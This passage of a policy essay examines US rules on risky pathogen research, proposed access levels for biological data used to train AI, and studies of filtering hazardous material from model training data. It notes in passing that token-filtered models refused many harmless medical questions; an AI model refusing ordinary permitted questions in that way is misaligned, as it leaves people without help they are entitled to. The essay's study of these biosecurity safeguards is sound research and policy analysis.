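Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The exemption covers building models and software and using them to design new forms of biological agents. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent.

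There are decent reasons for this. A computer model can't infect a laboratory worker. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics of gain-of-function research want scientists to use computer modelling instead, so it would be odd to restrict modelling too. Reviewing every bioinformatics project would overwhelm the review body. The administration is also trying to speed up research with AI, including in biotechnology, through its Genesis Mission, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*.

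But the exemption makes much more sense for accidents than for misuse. Computational research produces information, which can be hazardous without a laboratory. Suppose a federally funded group publishes a design and a company with no federal money later builds it. The review body would review neither project. The government would have divided dangerous work into two unreviewed parts, a mistake that the keystone principle guards against in secrecy law.

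The exception for entities of concern does not solve this, because it depends on who takes part and not on what the model can do. Two groups could build identical models, and the government would refuse funding only to the group with a listed foreign partner. The exception may be sensible as a rule about foreign competition, but it is a poor way to find dangerous models.

OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy sets no deadline for the group, doesn't name its members, and gives it no power to review or stop projects. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the NSABB had already discussed software that might identify how to make a pathogen spread faster. The group could still be useful if it tested models and recommended when to narrow the exemption, but the policy doesn't require it to do either.

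### What journals have to do

The policy requires very little of journals. It says that they "should consider" setting up review procedures for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and that editors "could consider" stricter review than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to identify such research in their cover letters, the authors have to describe their precautions and any limits on information that their funder imposed.

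Those limits could matter more than the advice to editors. A risk plan may include controls on sharing information and a requirement to warn the publisher before submission, and a researcher who accepts the money agrees to follow the plan. The funder can therefore bind an author, which the NSABB could not do in 2011, and can set the terms before anyone gives a talk about the work.

The policy, however, leaves in place the export-control rules that complicated redaction of the H5N1 papers. Under those rules, an agency that adds a publication condition to a grant may also make it harder for foreign scientists to work on the project. Agencies will need to say which conditions have this effect.

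No rules bind authors whose research had no federal funding. A journal that receives their manuscript may be the first outsider to assess it, and the journal can decide whether to have a procedure for doing so.

### The argument over the policy

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, presented the policy as the first explicit ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research. He also emphasised independent assessment and strong enforcement (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). HHS added that taxpayers should not pay for research that endangers them, and that the government would keep supporting vaccines and treatments.

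The case for a ban is stronger if the benefits are doubtful. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that such research has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease, but that there is no broad agreement on how much it has led directly to practical results. Defenders reply that viruses keep changing and that it is better to prepare for a change before it happens. Neither side can easily show what would have happened without the research.

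Supporters also have a good argument for dropping the list. A list is clear, but it misses anything its writers did not think of, as the European export rules missed H7N9 bird flu. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the work.

The drawback is vagueness. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes Lipsitch, who wanted stricter controls, as saying that the ways agencies might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. That seems right. The policy defines "potential" but not "substantial risk", although one phrase leads to a review and the other to a ban. It also states that some research should not go ahead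 in any circumstance, then adds in a footnote that reviewers should weigh the possible medical benefits. Guidance with worked examples or a few years of published decisions could fix much of this.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy's purpose was to "put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research. Supporters can point out that it leaves medical countermeasures alone and has a fast track for emergencies. But researchers who aren't sure whether to declare a project face months of review if they declare a harmless one, and could lose five years of funding if they fail to declare a dangerous one. Many will declare too much or change subject, and the review body may spend its 90 days on proposals that never needed review. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*,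 ASM's Allen Segal said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Those would reduce accidents, but they would not make a published result less useful to someone who wanted to misuse it.

The third objection is that the policy does not control privately funded research. In 2022 Boston University ran a disputed experiment that its officials considered outside the federal rules because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The new policy partly addresses such cases by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences money to look for risky projects funded by others and report them each year. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, though not doing so could cause them problems if they later apply for federal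 funding.

The executive order had asked for a strategy on research without federal funding by 1 November 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* noted that this deadline had passed. The July policy promises that a working group will explore the question. Stopping all such research would need new legislation, as the policy acknowledges, so no agency can fill this gap by writing better guidance.

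Critics have also objected to letting funders judge their own projects. *New USG DURC policy*, by the campaign group Biosafety Now, made this complaint about the 2024 rules, and Ehrlich had made a similar one about H5N1. The new review body is an improvement, since its members must have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it, and it only makes recommendations.

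### What many approved projects reveal together

Because the review body considers proposals one at a time, it could approve ten projects whose results are hazardous when combined, even if every researcher attests honestly and it classifies every proposal correctly.

The policy comes close to addressing this. It directs researchers to consider informational risks as well as biological ones, and its definition of serious harm can include an information hazard. A reviewer could therefore object to a project because of what its findings would reveal. A reviewer who happened to know about the other findings in a set could even object that the project would complete it, but the policy doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for those other findings.

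Several offices will see more than one project. The review body receives risky proposals from every agency and publishes an annual report on its recommendations. Agencies send annual reports to OSTP and two other White House offices. OSTP may also look at a sample of studies from different agencies, but only to check that the agencies apply the policy consistently. Two agencies could pass that check and still approve projects that are dangerous only when combined.

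An inventory of projects would help, and at least one department has tried to make one. In June 2025, the US Department of Agriculture told its organisations to list their gain-of-function projects in a single spreadsheet, with the amount spent and a short justification for each (USDA, 2025). Such a list is useful for deciding which projects to cut, but to find an aggregate hazard, someone would also have to record what each project is likely to reveal and compare the entries.

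Even a complete inventory of risky projects would leave out most of the relevant material. Pieces that are dangerous only in combination look harmless on their own, so most will come from projects with negative attestations. Others will come from computational work, private companies and foreign laboratories. The definition also covers only research with a biological agent, so it would exclude a review article that pulls the pieces together, although expert synthesis may be the step that makes them dangerous.

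Congress has considered the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a permanent review board. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the bill. The board would be more independent of the funders, but it would still review funding proposals. A proposed Pathogen Data Board would deal with datasets rather than proposals.

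### Could a standing reviewer fill the gap?

Research oversight lacks a reviewer who would read the literature as it accumulates, judge what the findings make possible in combination, and warn funders before they pay for the last piece. This reviewer could cover private, foreign and computational research as soon as it was published, which no funder's review can do.

The reviewer could not check every combination, because a thousand papers contain about 166 million sets of three. The practical method is to start with a harmful capability, list what a person would need to achieve it, and track which items are still missing. The same reasoning applies in the five-piece calculation.

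Invented numbers can give a rough estimate of the staffing needed. Suppose the reviewer screens 10,000 papers a year, ten of which complete a hazardous set, and catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The reviewer would flag about 209 papers, 200 of them harmless. At half an hour a paper, screening would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time staff. A closer look at each flagged paper might take two days, which would require two more people. But NSABB members spent hundreds of hours on two H5N1 manuscripts, and at 200 hours a paper the closer look would require about 25 people.

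Even that is a small office by government standards, so salaries are probably not the main obstacle. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If each of the 200 harmless papers delayed a related project by 90 days, the delays would add up to about 49 years of research time. The assumed detection rate is also generous, since nobody knows whether experts can spot even five hazardous combinations out of ten, let alone nine.

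A reviewer's list of harmful capabilities and the pieces still missing from each would be more dangerous than most of the papers it covers. The Energy Department withheld the Nth Country bibliography for a similar reason. The government could probably classify the list, since it would be an official analysis that reveals new relationships. But a researcher who lost a grant because of the list could not see the reason, and Pozen's complaint about claims that nobody can disprove would fully apply. An AI model could do the first screening more cheaply, but a model trained to find these combinations would need as much protection as the list.

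A standing reviewer might have helped in the H5N1 case, but only partly. Before 2011, someone who had read about the individual genetic changes might have warned NIH what two of its projects could reveal, and NIH could then have discussed publication before the work began. But reading could not have shown what the changes did in combination, because that took an experiment. Such a reviewer is better at noticing when known findings fit together than at predicting new ones.

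Under the existing policy, the review body writes its own procedures and criteria. As a cheaper first step, it could ask what each proposal's results would add to earlier approvals and to the published literature, and keep a confidential record of the answers. This would miss pieces from projects the body never sees, but it would require no new law and few extra staff.

Before creating a review office, the government could also test whether experts can predict which subjects will lead to hazardous findings. It could give them the literature on several subjects up to a past date, including some where a hazardous finding followed and some where none did, and ask which subjects worried them. The test would need experts who did not already know the outcomes, and they may be hard to find for famous cases. If the experts could not tell the two groups apart, the office would mostly cause delays.

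## Restricting access to new biological data

When a laboratory finishes an approved project, it often puts its data in a public database, where anyone can download it and use it to train a model. The July 2026 policy does little about this because it exempts most work done only on a computer. A group of scientists and lawyers has proposed that governments control access to the riskiest new data before model developers get it.

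The proposal grew out of a 2025 meeting marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists had debated the safety of genetic engineering. Afterwards, more than 100 researchers endorsed a statement calling for steps to stop people using AI for "deliberately harmful applications such as bioweapons development", including controls on access to data. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) expanded on that call in a *Science* paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Their companion workshop paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describes the proposal in more detail.

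More than 100 researchers endorsed the general call to govern the data, but not the scheme itself. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* overstated their support by reporting that they had endorsed a framework for governing it. The two papers have 15 authors between them.

One reason to control data is that the alternatives are worse. In Fordham Now's *Could AI be used to make bioweapons*, Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, says biological models are hard to regulate because more and more people can afford to build them. But good biological data still take money and expertise to produce. Developers who left viral data out of training also found that their models got worse at tasks involving viruses. Publishing the weights of such a model is less risky if nobody can get the missing data to fine-tune it.

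Berke, Crawford and colleagues had already examined the risks of biological training data, and ways to govern them, in a June 2025 RAND paper, *Data and AI-enabled biological design*. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an exception to the general neglect of data in AI governance. Berke later co-wrote the workshop paper.

### Five levels of control

The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from them.

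| Level | What the data could teach a model | Condition of access | Main added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect complex organisms | Managed access | Usage logs, download limits, alerts for odd behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive and reach new hosts | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
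| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread and cause illness | Approval of the particular use | Trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | How potential pandemic viruses could become worse than their natural forms | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

Each level includes the safeguards of the one below. The names are modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated, so an experiment in a laboratory at the highest biosafety level can produce BDL-0 data.

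Some of these safeguards are far from ready. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hidden marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, that recognising users by how they type takes months of tracking, and that durably masking data during research may be impossible. Identity checks and logs are much more ordinary and would probably provide most of the protection in the early years. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, the *Science* paper's senior author, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that even minor barriers would help, because anyone can now download such data anonymously. That seems right for an impulsive person, but less so for someone patient enough to get a job at an accredited laboratory.

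The interviewer in that podcast estimated that about 1% of all biological data would face new restrictions. Virologists would face restrictions on a much larger share of the data they use.

### How a trusted research environment works

In a trusted research environment, the data stay on a secure system and approved researchers send their code to it. OpenSAFELY, a British platform that began in 2020, works this way with medical records. Pannu says it covers 95% of the UK population and lets researchers analyse the records without seeing them.

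Many such environments follow a checklist called the Five Safes, which covers people, projects, data, settings and outputs. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would apply it roughly as follows. The operator verifies the researchers and has them sign an agreement limiting what they may do. The operator stores only the data their project needs, on isolated machines that accept no connections from the internet. Before any result leaves, a person checks it for private information and for anything that would help someone make a dangerous organism.

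Training an AI model makes this harder, because the weights hold much of what the model learned from the data, and anyone who copies them out also gets part of the dataset's value. The workshop paper therefore recommends a ban on exporting raw weights if the training data were highly hazardous, so researchers could use those models only inside the environment. Health researchers have shown that good statistical work is possible under such rules, but the paper acknowledges that they have not shown this for large AI training runs, which may need special computing clusters or a deal with a cloud company. Pannu's testimony to Congress, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (2025), suggested a secure cloud system at the Department of Energy as one possible template.

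Checking outputs one at a time has the same weakness as checking papers one at a time. A researcher could export fifty individually harmless summaries over a year and combine them elsewhere. Unlike a journal editor, the operator has a record of all fifty, but somebody would have to review that record as a whole. The workshop paper's description of output checking does not include such a review.

Even so, an environment like this would provide much of what the NSABB wanted in 2012, a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. Export controls and freedom-of-information law could still hinder sharing, as they did then. Bloomfield has said that vetted private institutions could host the data, which might avoid the freedom-of-information problem.

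### One dataset from plan to appeal

Suppose a university laboratory plans to collect a large new dataset on a family of viruses that infect people. Before it starts, the lead researcher classifies the data, ideally using a simple tool with questions about which viruses the team will study, what it will measure and how much data it will collect. In this case, the tool classifies the data as BDL-3.

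A university or regional committee reviews the classification by a fixed deadline. A national board would review the most worrying types of experiment itself. If the laboratory thinks its data belong in BDL-2, it can appeal to an independent body. If it loses the appeal, it does the experiments and deposits the data in a trusted research environment.

A year later, a small company asks to use the data to design a vaccine. Its scientists prove who they are, sign the access agreement and describe the project. If the reviewers approve, the company runs its code inside the environment, where software scores each job for risk and passes doubtful ones to a person. If the reviewers refuse, the company can appeal.

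The best feature of this process is that the researcher classifies the data before collecting them, and so before anyone could have posted them online or described them at a conference. But this early classification is a guess, and a dataset that sounded routine on the form could turn out to be unusually informative. A workable version would need a second review after collection.

The review process would also need a rule for missed deadlines. The workshop paper proposes a guaranteed timeline for researchers but gives no number of days and does not explain what happens if the committee is late. If the data then become open, an overworked committee will release some that should have stayed restricted. If the data stay restricted, the guarantee will do little to limit how long researchers wait.

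### Who would make the rules

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write and regularly revise the classification rules. The system would follow four principles that they draw from the history of research oversight.

They want clear rules that leave little to local judgment. They complain that dual-use policies have asked scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, a question two careful people may answer differently. Their own definitions are currently about as vague, since every level from BDL-1 upwards covers data "reasonably anticipated" to enable a model to learn something. They know the levels are a first draft and want the Board to replace such wording with specific virus families, data types and quantities.

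They also want a neutral arbiter that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them. Ehrlich had asked for something similar after the H5N1 dispute. The process they propose still starts with the researcher and usually a committee at the researcher's own institution, so its neutrality depends on how closely the Board supervises those committees.

The demand for deadlines and appeals comes from experience with genetic privacy. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. Some scientists have found the decisions arbitrary, and appealing them is difficult or impossible.

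Finally, the rules would apply to everyone, including companies with no federal money. This would fill the largest gap in the July 2026 policy but would be the hardest part to enact. A funder can make restrictions a condition of a grant, but a law that stopped a private laboratory from publishing its own data might face a challenge as a restraint on speech. The *Progressive* case offers little guidance on who would win, because it ended without a ruling on appeal. If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues would have NIH start with its own grantees, as it did with genetic engineering in the 1970s. That would be quicker, but it would again leave out companies with no federal money.

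Others have proposed giving this work to different institutions. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, recommended that an office in the Department of Energy manage and store biological data. According to Pannu, Congress was considering a bill in December 2025 to create such a "Web of Biological Data", with tiers of access. She also wanted the White House science office to write a standard framework for the controls.

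*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, Harvard's Belfer Center, August 2026) recommends creating a dedicated federal office for biological data, making wider use of access controls based on sensitivity, and requiring AI developers to be more open about the biological data they train on. The same month, RAND researcher Guerra told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that the country should build "biodata factories" to help cure diseases, while reserving the data most open to misuse for legitimate scientists.

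An office that both promotes the use of biological data and restricts access to it would have more money and more support in Congress than a pure regulator. But it would be judged partly on how much data it gets people to use, which would give it the conflict of interest that a neutral arbiter is supposed to avoid.

### Combinations that would still escape

The scheme deals with some aggregate hazards better than project review does, because it assigns a level to a dataset based on what a model could learn from all of it. The Board's rules would also consider quantity, so a large collection could face controls that a few records would not. For restricted data, the provider's software could flag a user who assembles an unusual combination of datasets, and from BDL-2 upwards it could do so across institutions.

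Such alerts will be hard to interpret, though. Scientists often make discoveries by combining data that nobody has combined before, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that providers lack a good record of normal behaviour to compare users with.

Quantity limits raise the same problem as the missile silos. Suppose the Board restricts any dataset with more than 10,000 measurements of a certain kind, and five laboratories each publish 4,000. None of them exceeds the limit, but anyone can download all 20,000. The Board could instead count everything already published on the subject. The third laboratory would then take the total to 12,000 and face restrictions, although its data are no more revealing than those the first two published without restriction.

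Most pieces of an aggregate hazard will be classified as BDL-0, where monitoring is optional and people can download data without leaving a record. The software can therefore detect odd combinations only among datasets that somebody has already judged risky.

The scheme covers only newly created data, and it is also unclear whether new arrangements of old data would count. Someone who gathered thousands of published measurements, corrected the errors and put them in one format would produce a dataset much more useful for training than the scattered originals. Quist would have called the corrections substantive value and let officials assess them. The Board would need a rule on this, and a strict one could apply to any scientist who writes a careful review.

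The scheme does not cover written knowledge. A language model can learn from papers and manuals, and the missing piece may be a general laboratory technique with no connection to any pathogen dataset. *From capability uplift to capability governance* suggests assessing data, models and other components together to see whether combining them produces new speed, scale, access or autonomy, which people who classify datasets are not in a position to judge.

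Under the Belfer report's transparency requirement, developers would have to disclose their biological training data, so a regulator could see which datasets, including open ones, had been used in the same model. The US government could also check the data it compiles itself. Pannu notes that the Genesis Mission will bring federal scientific datasets together for AI. Its staff will have a list of those datasets and could assess what a model would learn from the combined data before releasing it.

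*Know your scientist* proposes that research institutions vouch for people who want to use biological AI tools, and that the tools' providers look for worrying patterns in each person's use over time. Data providers could adopt both measures. Two approved users who divided a project between them would still be hard to catch.

### Whether models need the restricted data

The scheme depends on a model's abilities staying close to the information in its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues think it is hard to predict how a virus will behave in a living body from its genetic sequence alone, so a model would need measurements of that behaviour. But they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well some viruses will do. If models get much better at this, controls on the measurements will achieve little.

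The evidence from models trained without viral data only partly supports the assumption. It shows that removing a broad class of data weakens a model, but the developers removed sequences, many of them already public, while the scheme's strictest controls are for new data of other kinds. Nobody has shown how much those data would add to a model that already has everything on the internet. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls*, which supports controls, says they could gain meaningful time but that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm this.

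The experiment would be simple in outline. A secure laboratory could train matched models on different amounts of a given kind of data, including none, and test them on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The results would also show whether the Board's quantity limits were roughly right.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) raised a different doubt, that nobody can reliably pick out the risky data points in advance. The alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which would greatly hinder useful research. Supporters of the levels can answer that they would restrict access without deleting anything, so a mistake would mean some paperwork and delay for an honest researcher. That is a good reply if the trusted research environments work well, but if they are slow or short of computing power, restricting data will be nearly the same as excluding it.

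Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, argue that concentrating on dual-use risk makes policy reactive, and that governments should also invest in the benefits they want. A secure data repository can both reduce risk and support useful research. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, says that American biological data are scattered across incompatible systems, and a well-run repository would give researchers cleaner data in a common format.

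All these proposals would leave existing data public. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who signed the statement after the Asilomar anniversary, thinks that trying to remove them would probably be futile and could harm public health systems that rely on them. She adds that most of the data needed for future models do not exist yet. How much restricting new data helps depends on how fast data accumulate. If the amount in a field doubled every two years, three quarters of it would be new four years after the rules took effect. But the older quarter would still be public, and it may be enough for some purposes.

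### The COVID-19 test

During an outbreak, doctors and vaccine designers need data immediately. The workshop paper recommends lifting restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and continuing outbreak, and the *Science* paper would let expert panels make such exceptions.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) tests this idea against the first weeks of 2020. Scientists shared the virus's genome openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered cells, and companies were using the results to choose vaccine candidates. The World Health Organization did not declare a pandemic until March. A panel deciding whether to lift the restrictions would have had to act before anyone knew how serious the virus was, and it might not have met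 by then.

According to Pannu, the Chinese researcher who released the genome did not ask his government for permission. A system that requires approval for release would have made that kind of decision harder. Even the genome might have been BDL-1 data on a literal reading of the workshop paper.

Pannu also points out, correctly, that clinical trials, regulation and distribution took far longer than designing the vaccine on a computer. But the objection still stands, because those later steps could not start without a design, so a week lost at the beginning could delay all of them by a week.

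She adds that the designers moved quickly because of years of earlier research on the related virus that causes SARS. An outbreak exception would not have covered most of that research while it was being done. Under the proposed levels, some of the data might have been kept in a trusted research environment. Approved scientists could have used it there, but a newcomer in January 2020 would have had to apply for access.

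A better exception would apply automatically. The rules could leave data on any virus newly found in patients open until the Board decided otherwise, so a slow decision would delay the restriction rather than the outbreak response. But nobody can withdraw data once it is public, so every outbreak would add to the public data on that virus, including whatever would be most useful to someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous.

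### Other countries and smaller laboratories

A dataset that one country restricts may be free to download from another. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules. Pannu is hopeful because a state could not easily protect its own people from a pandemic virus without being noticed, which makes such a virus a poor weapon. She thinks China has as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic.

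Governments can share that interest and still disagree about who should hold the data. The United States has already begun to restrict some data by nationality. In a public comment to NIH, FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, supported the agency's work to stop China from relying on federally funded genetic databases, which included cutting off access to some of them. A Chinese scientist might reasonably conclude that a new system of American controls had the same purpose. Some countries may respond by building their own closed collections. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what models could do with data that a state or company keeps private. Countries that supply virus samples would also want a say, as they did in the H5N1 dispute.

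Within a country, the rules would burden small laboratories most. A large university can pay staff to handle applications, while a small team may choose another subject instead. Secure environments with enough computing power for AI are also expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a platform and would let usage fees help cover its running costs, but even modest fees could exclude researchers in poorer countries, where outbreaks often begin. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) consider the same problem for finished models and recommend matching the checks on users to the risk of each tool.

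Restricting access to data can also hurt a scientist's career. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic who sits on promotion committees, observes that those committees took years to give credit for openly shared software, and that most would still not count a controlled release as much of a contribution. That remark was about models, but a scientist who deposits data in a secure environment has the same problem. Other researchers will use and cite the data less than if she had posted them for anyone to download. Funders could change this more cheaply than they could build a secure platform, by counting a restricted deposit as equal to a public one when they judge grant applications.

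## Removing hazardous material from training data

Controls on new biological data would not stop AI developers from training on data that is already public, but developers can choose to filter out hazardous material. Filtering can keep a model from learning that material, though it does not make the material harder to find elsewhere. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because people who download one can remove safeguards that the developer added after training.

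### How a filter works

Filtering starts by scoring each document for how likely it is to contain unwanted material. The scorer can be a list of keywords, a small model trained on labelled examples, or a large model that follows written instructions. The developer sets a threshold, removes every document that scores above it, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. The developer then tests this model for the abilities it wanted to remove and the ones it wanted to keep. It also has to train a matching model on unfiltered data to find out what the filter changed.

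Making a finished model forget hazardous material would be much cheaper than retraining it without that material. But *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, explains that methods for doing this can leave some of the knowledge behind or damage the model's other abilities.

At any realistic threshold, the filter misses some hazardous documents and removes some harmless ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a collection has 100 million documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous. With a high threshold, the filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 2% of the harmless ones. With a low threshold, it catches 99% and wrongly removes 10%.

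| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 95,000 | 99,000 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 1,998,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Share of removed documents that are hazardous | 4.5% | 1.0% |

Hazardous documents are so rare that more than 95% of what the filter removes is harmless, even at the high threshold. Moving to the low threshold catches 4,000 more hazardous documents but also removes about 8 million additional harmless ones, or roughly 2,000 for each additional hazardous document caught.

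A filter for biological hazards will make most of its mistakes on biology. Losing a random 2% of the harmless documents would hardly matter, but if the collection had 4 million harmless documents on biology and all 2 million mistakes fell on those, the model would lose half of them.

The rarity of hazardous documents also makes classifiers look better in tests than in use. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The high-threshold filter would score 0.96 on a test set in which half the documents are hazardous, but only 0.09 on the full collection.

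The only reliable way to judge a filter is to train a model on the data it lets through. Chen and colleagues found another reason to distrust classifiers' test scores. They tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model given written instructions scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they tried it as a second check on the smaller one. The filter then stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on everything. They suspect the test documents differed too much from real ones.

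### Language models trained on filtered text

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on about 550 billion tokens each. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Their filter first used a keyword list to pick out documents with several suspicious terms, then a small classifier to judge whether each one was about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents passed the keyword stage and needed no further check, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training did. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had picked out, which was 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of a smaller, more specialised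 set that the models trained on last. A milder version removed the same documents from the main data but used the classifier on the final set, where it removed 5%. The team also replaced removed documents with science documents that the classifier had approved, so that the models would not lose general scientific knowledge.

To measure the result, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

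On the first version, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training worked slightly better. On the second, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge or common sense.

Filtering had a much clearer advantage when the researchers tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms. They expect an adversary to have more trouble finding good data than paying for computing power, which supports combining filtering with controls on the data.

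In another experiment, they trained models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The training didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at guessing the answers.

Filtering does not seem to work equally well for all kinds of material. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge, whereas a scientific fact comes from a small part of the training data. If they are right, filtering is better suited to hazardous knowledge than to most other problems with AI behaviour.

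The experiment has several limits. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original test, so it was weak by 2025 standards and had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove. The questions tested recall, not the ability to carry out a project. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied after training.

EleutherAI nevertheless thinks that open-model developers should start with the training data. In a blog post about its *Deep Ignorance* project, it criticises the usual practice of applying safeguards designed for closed models to open ones, where people can undo them easily and sometimes by accident.

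Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of medium-sized models, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop in knowledge of harmless subjects. They called this a 33% reduction because random guessing would score 25%, and filtering removed about a third of the 8.7 points above that. The calculation is correct, but the absolute drop is only 2.9 points. The unfiltered models also scored barely better than chance, so they are a poor test of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

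### Does filtering still work in larger models?

A more capable model might work out what the filter removed, or learn it from a few documents that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford (2026) looked for signs of this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by training models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have too little dangerous knowledge to measure, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping biology and other subjects.

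Researchers have compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. If a news report about a war includes two sentences on a disease outbreak, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole report, but a token filter can hide those two sentences and keep the rest.

Both filters, hiding tokens and removing documents, became more effective as the models grew. For the largest model, hiding tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting the computing power for ordinary training by a factor of more than 7,000. Removing documents had the same effect as cutting it by a factor of about 30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Hiding tokens slightly reduced scores in biology but not in more distant subjects.

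Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers added random errors to the labels, the filter quickly became less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage. They could compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold for removing text. This removes nearly all the medical text and a lot of other text too, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left, although it performs somewhat worse overall.

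Token filtering also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. This is surprising because a model would seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford think the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model trained on filtered documents also refused many harmless questions.

These results suggest that increasing a model's size does not by itself make filtering ineffective, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of examples. Medicine is also unusually easy to filter out, because it is a huge subject with its own vocabulary and the researchers did not mind losing all of it. A developer would find it harder to remove a narrow hazard from within biology.

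### Which developers filter

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading developers used basic filtering for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. O'Brien and colleagues had also listed Anthropic, but found that no leading developer gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. A developer that says it filters its data could therefore mean anything from applying a short keyword list to removing a whole science.

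Anthropic has since become less enthusiastic about filtering. After the 2025 study, a member of its safeguards staff said the company did not consider it the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. He said that removing only the most directly relevant text had little effect, and that removing enough to make a difference would probably have taken away too much of the model's useful biology and chemistry. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how hard the company tried.

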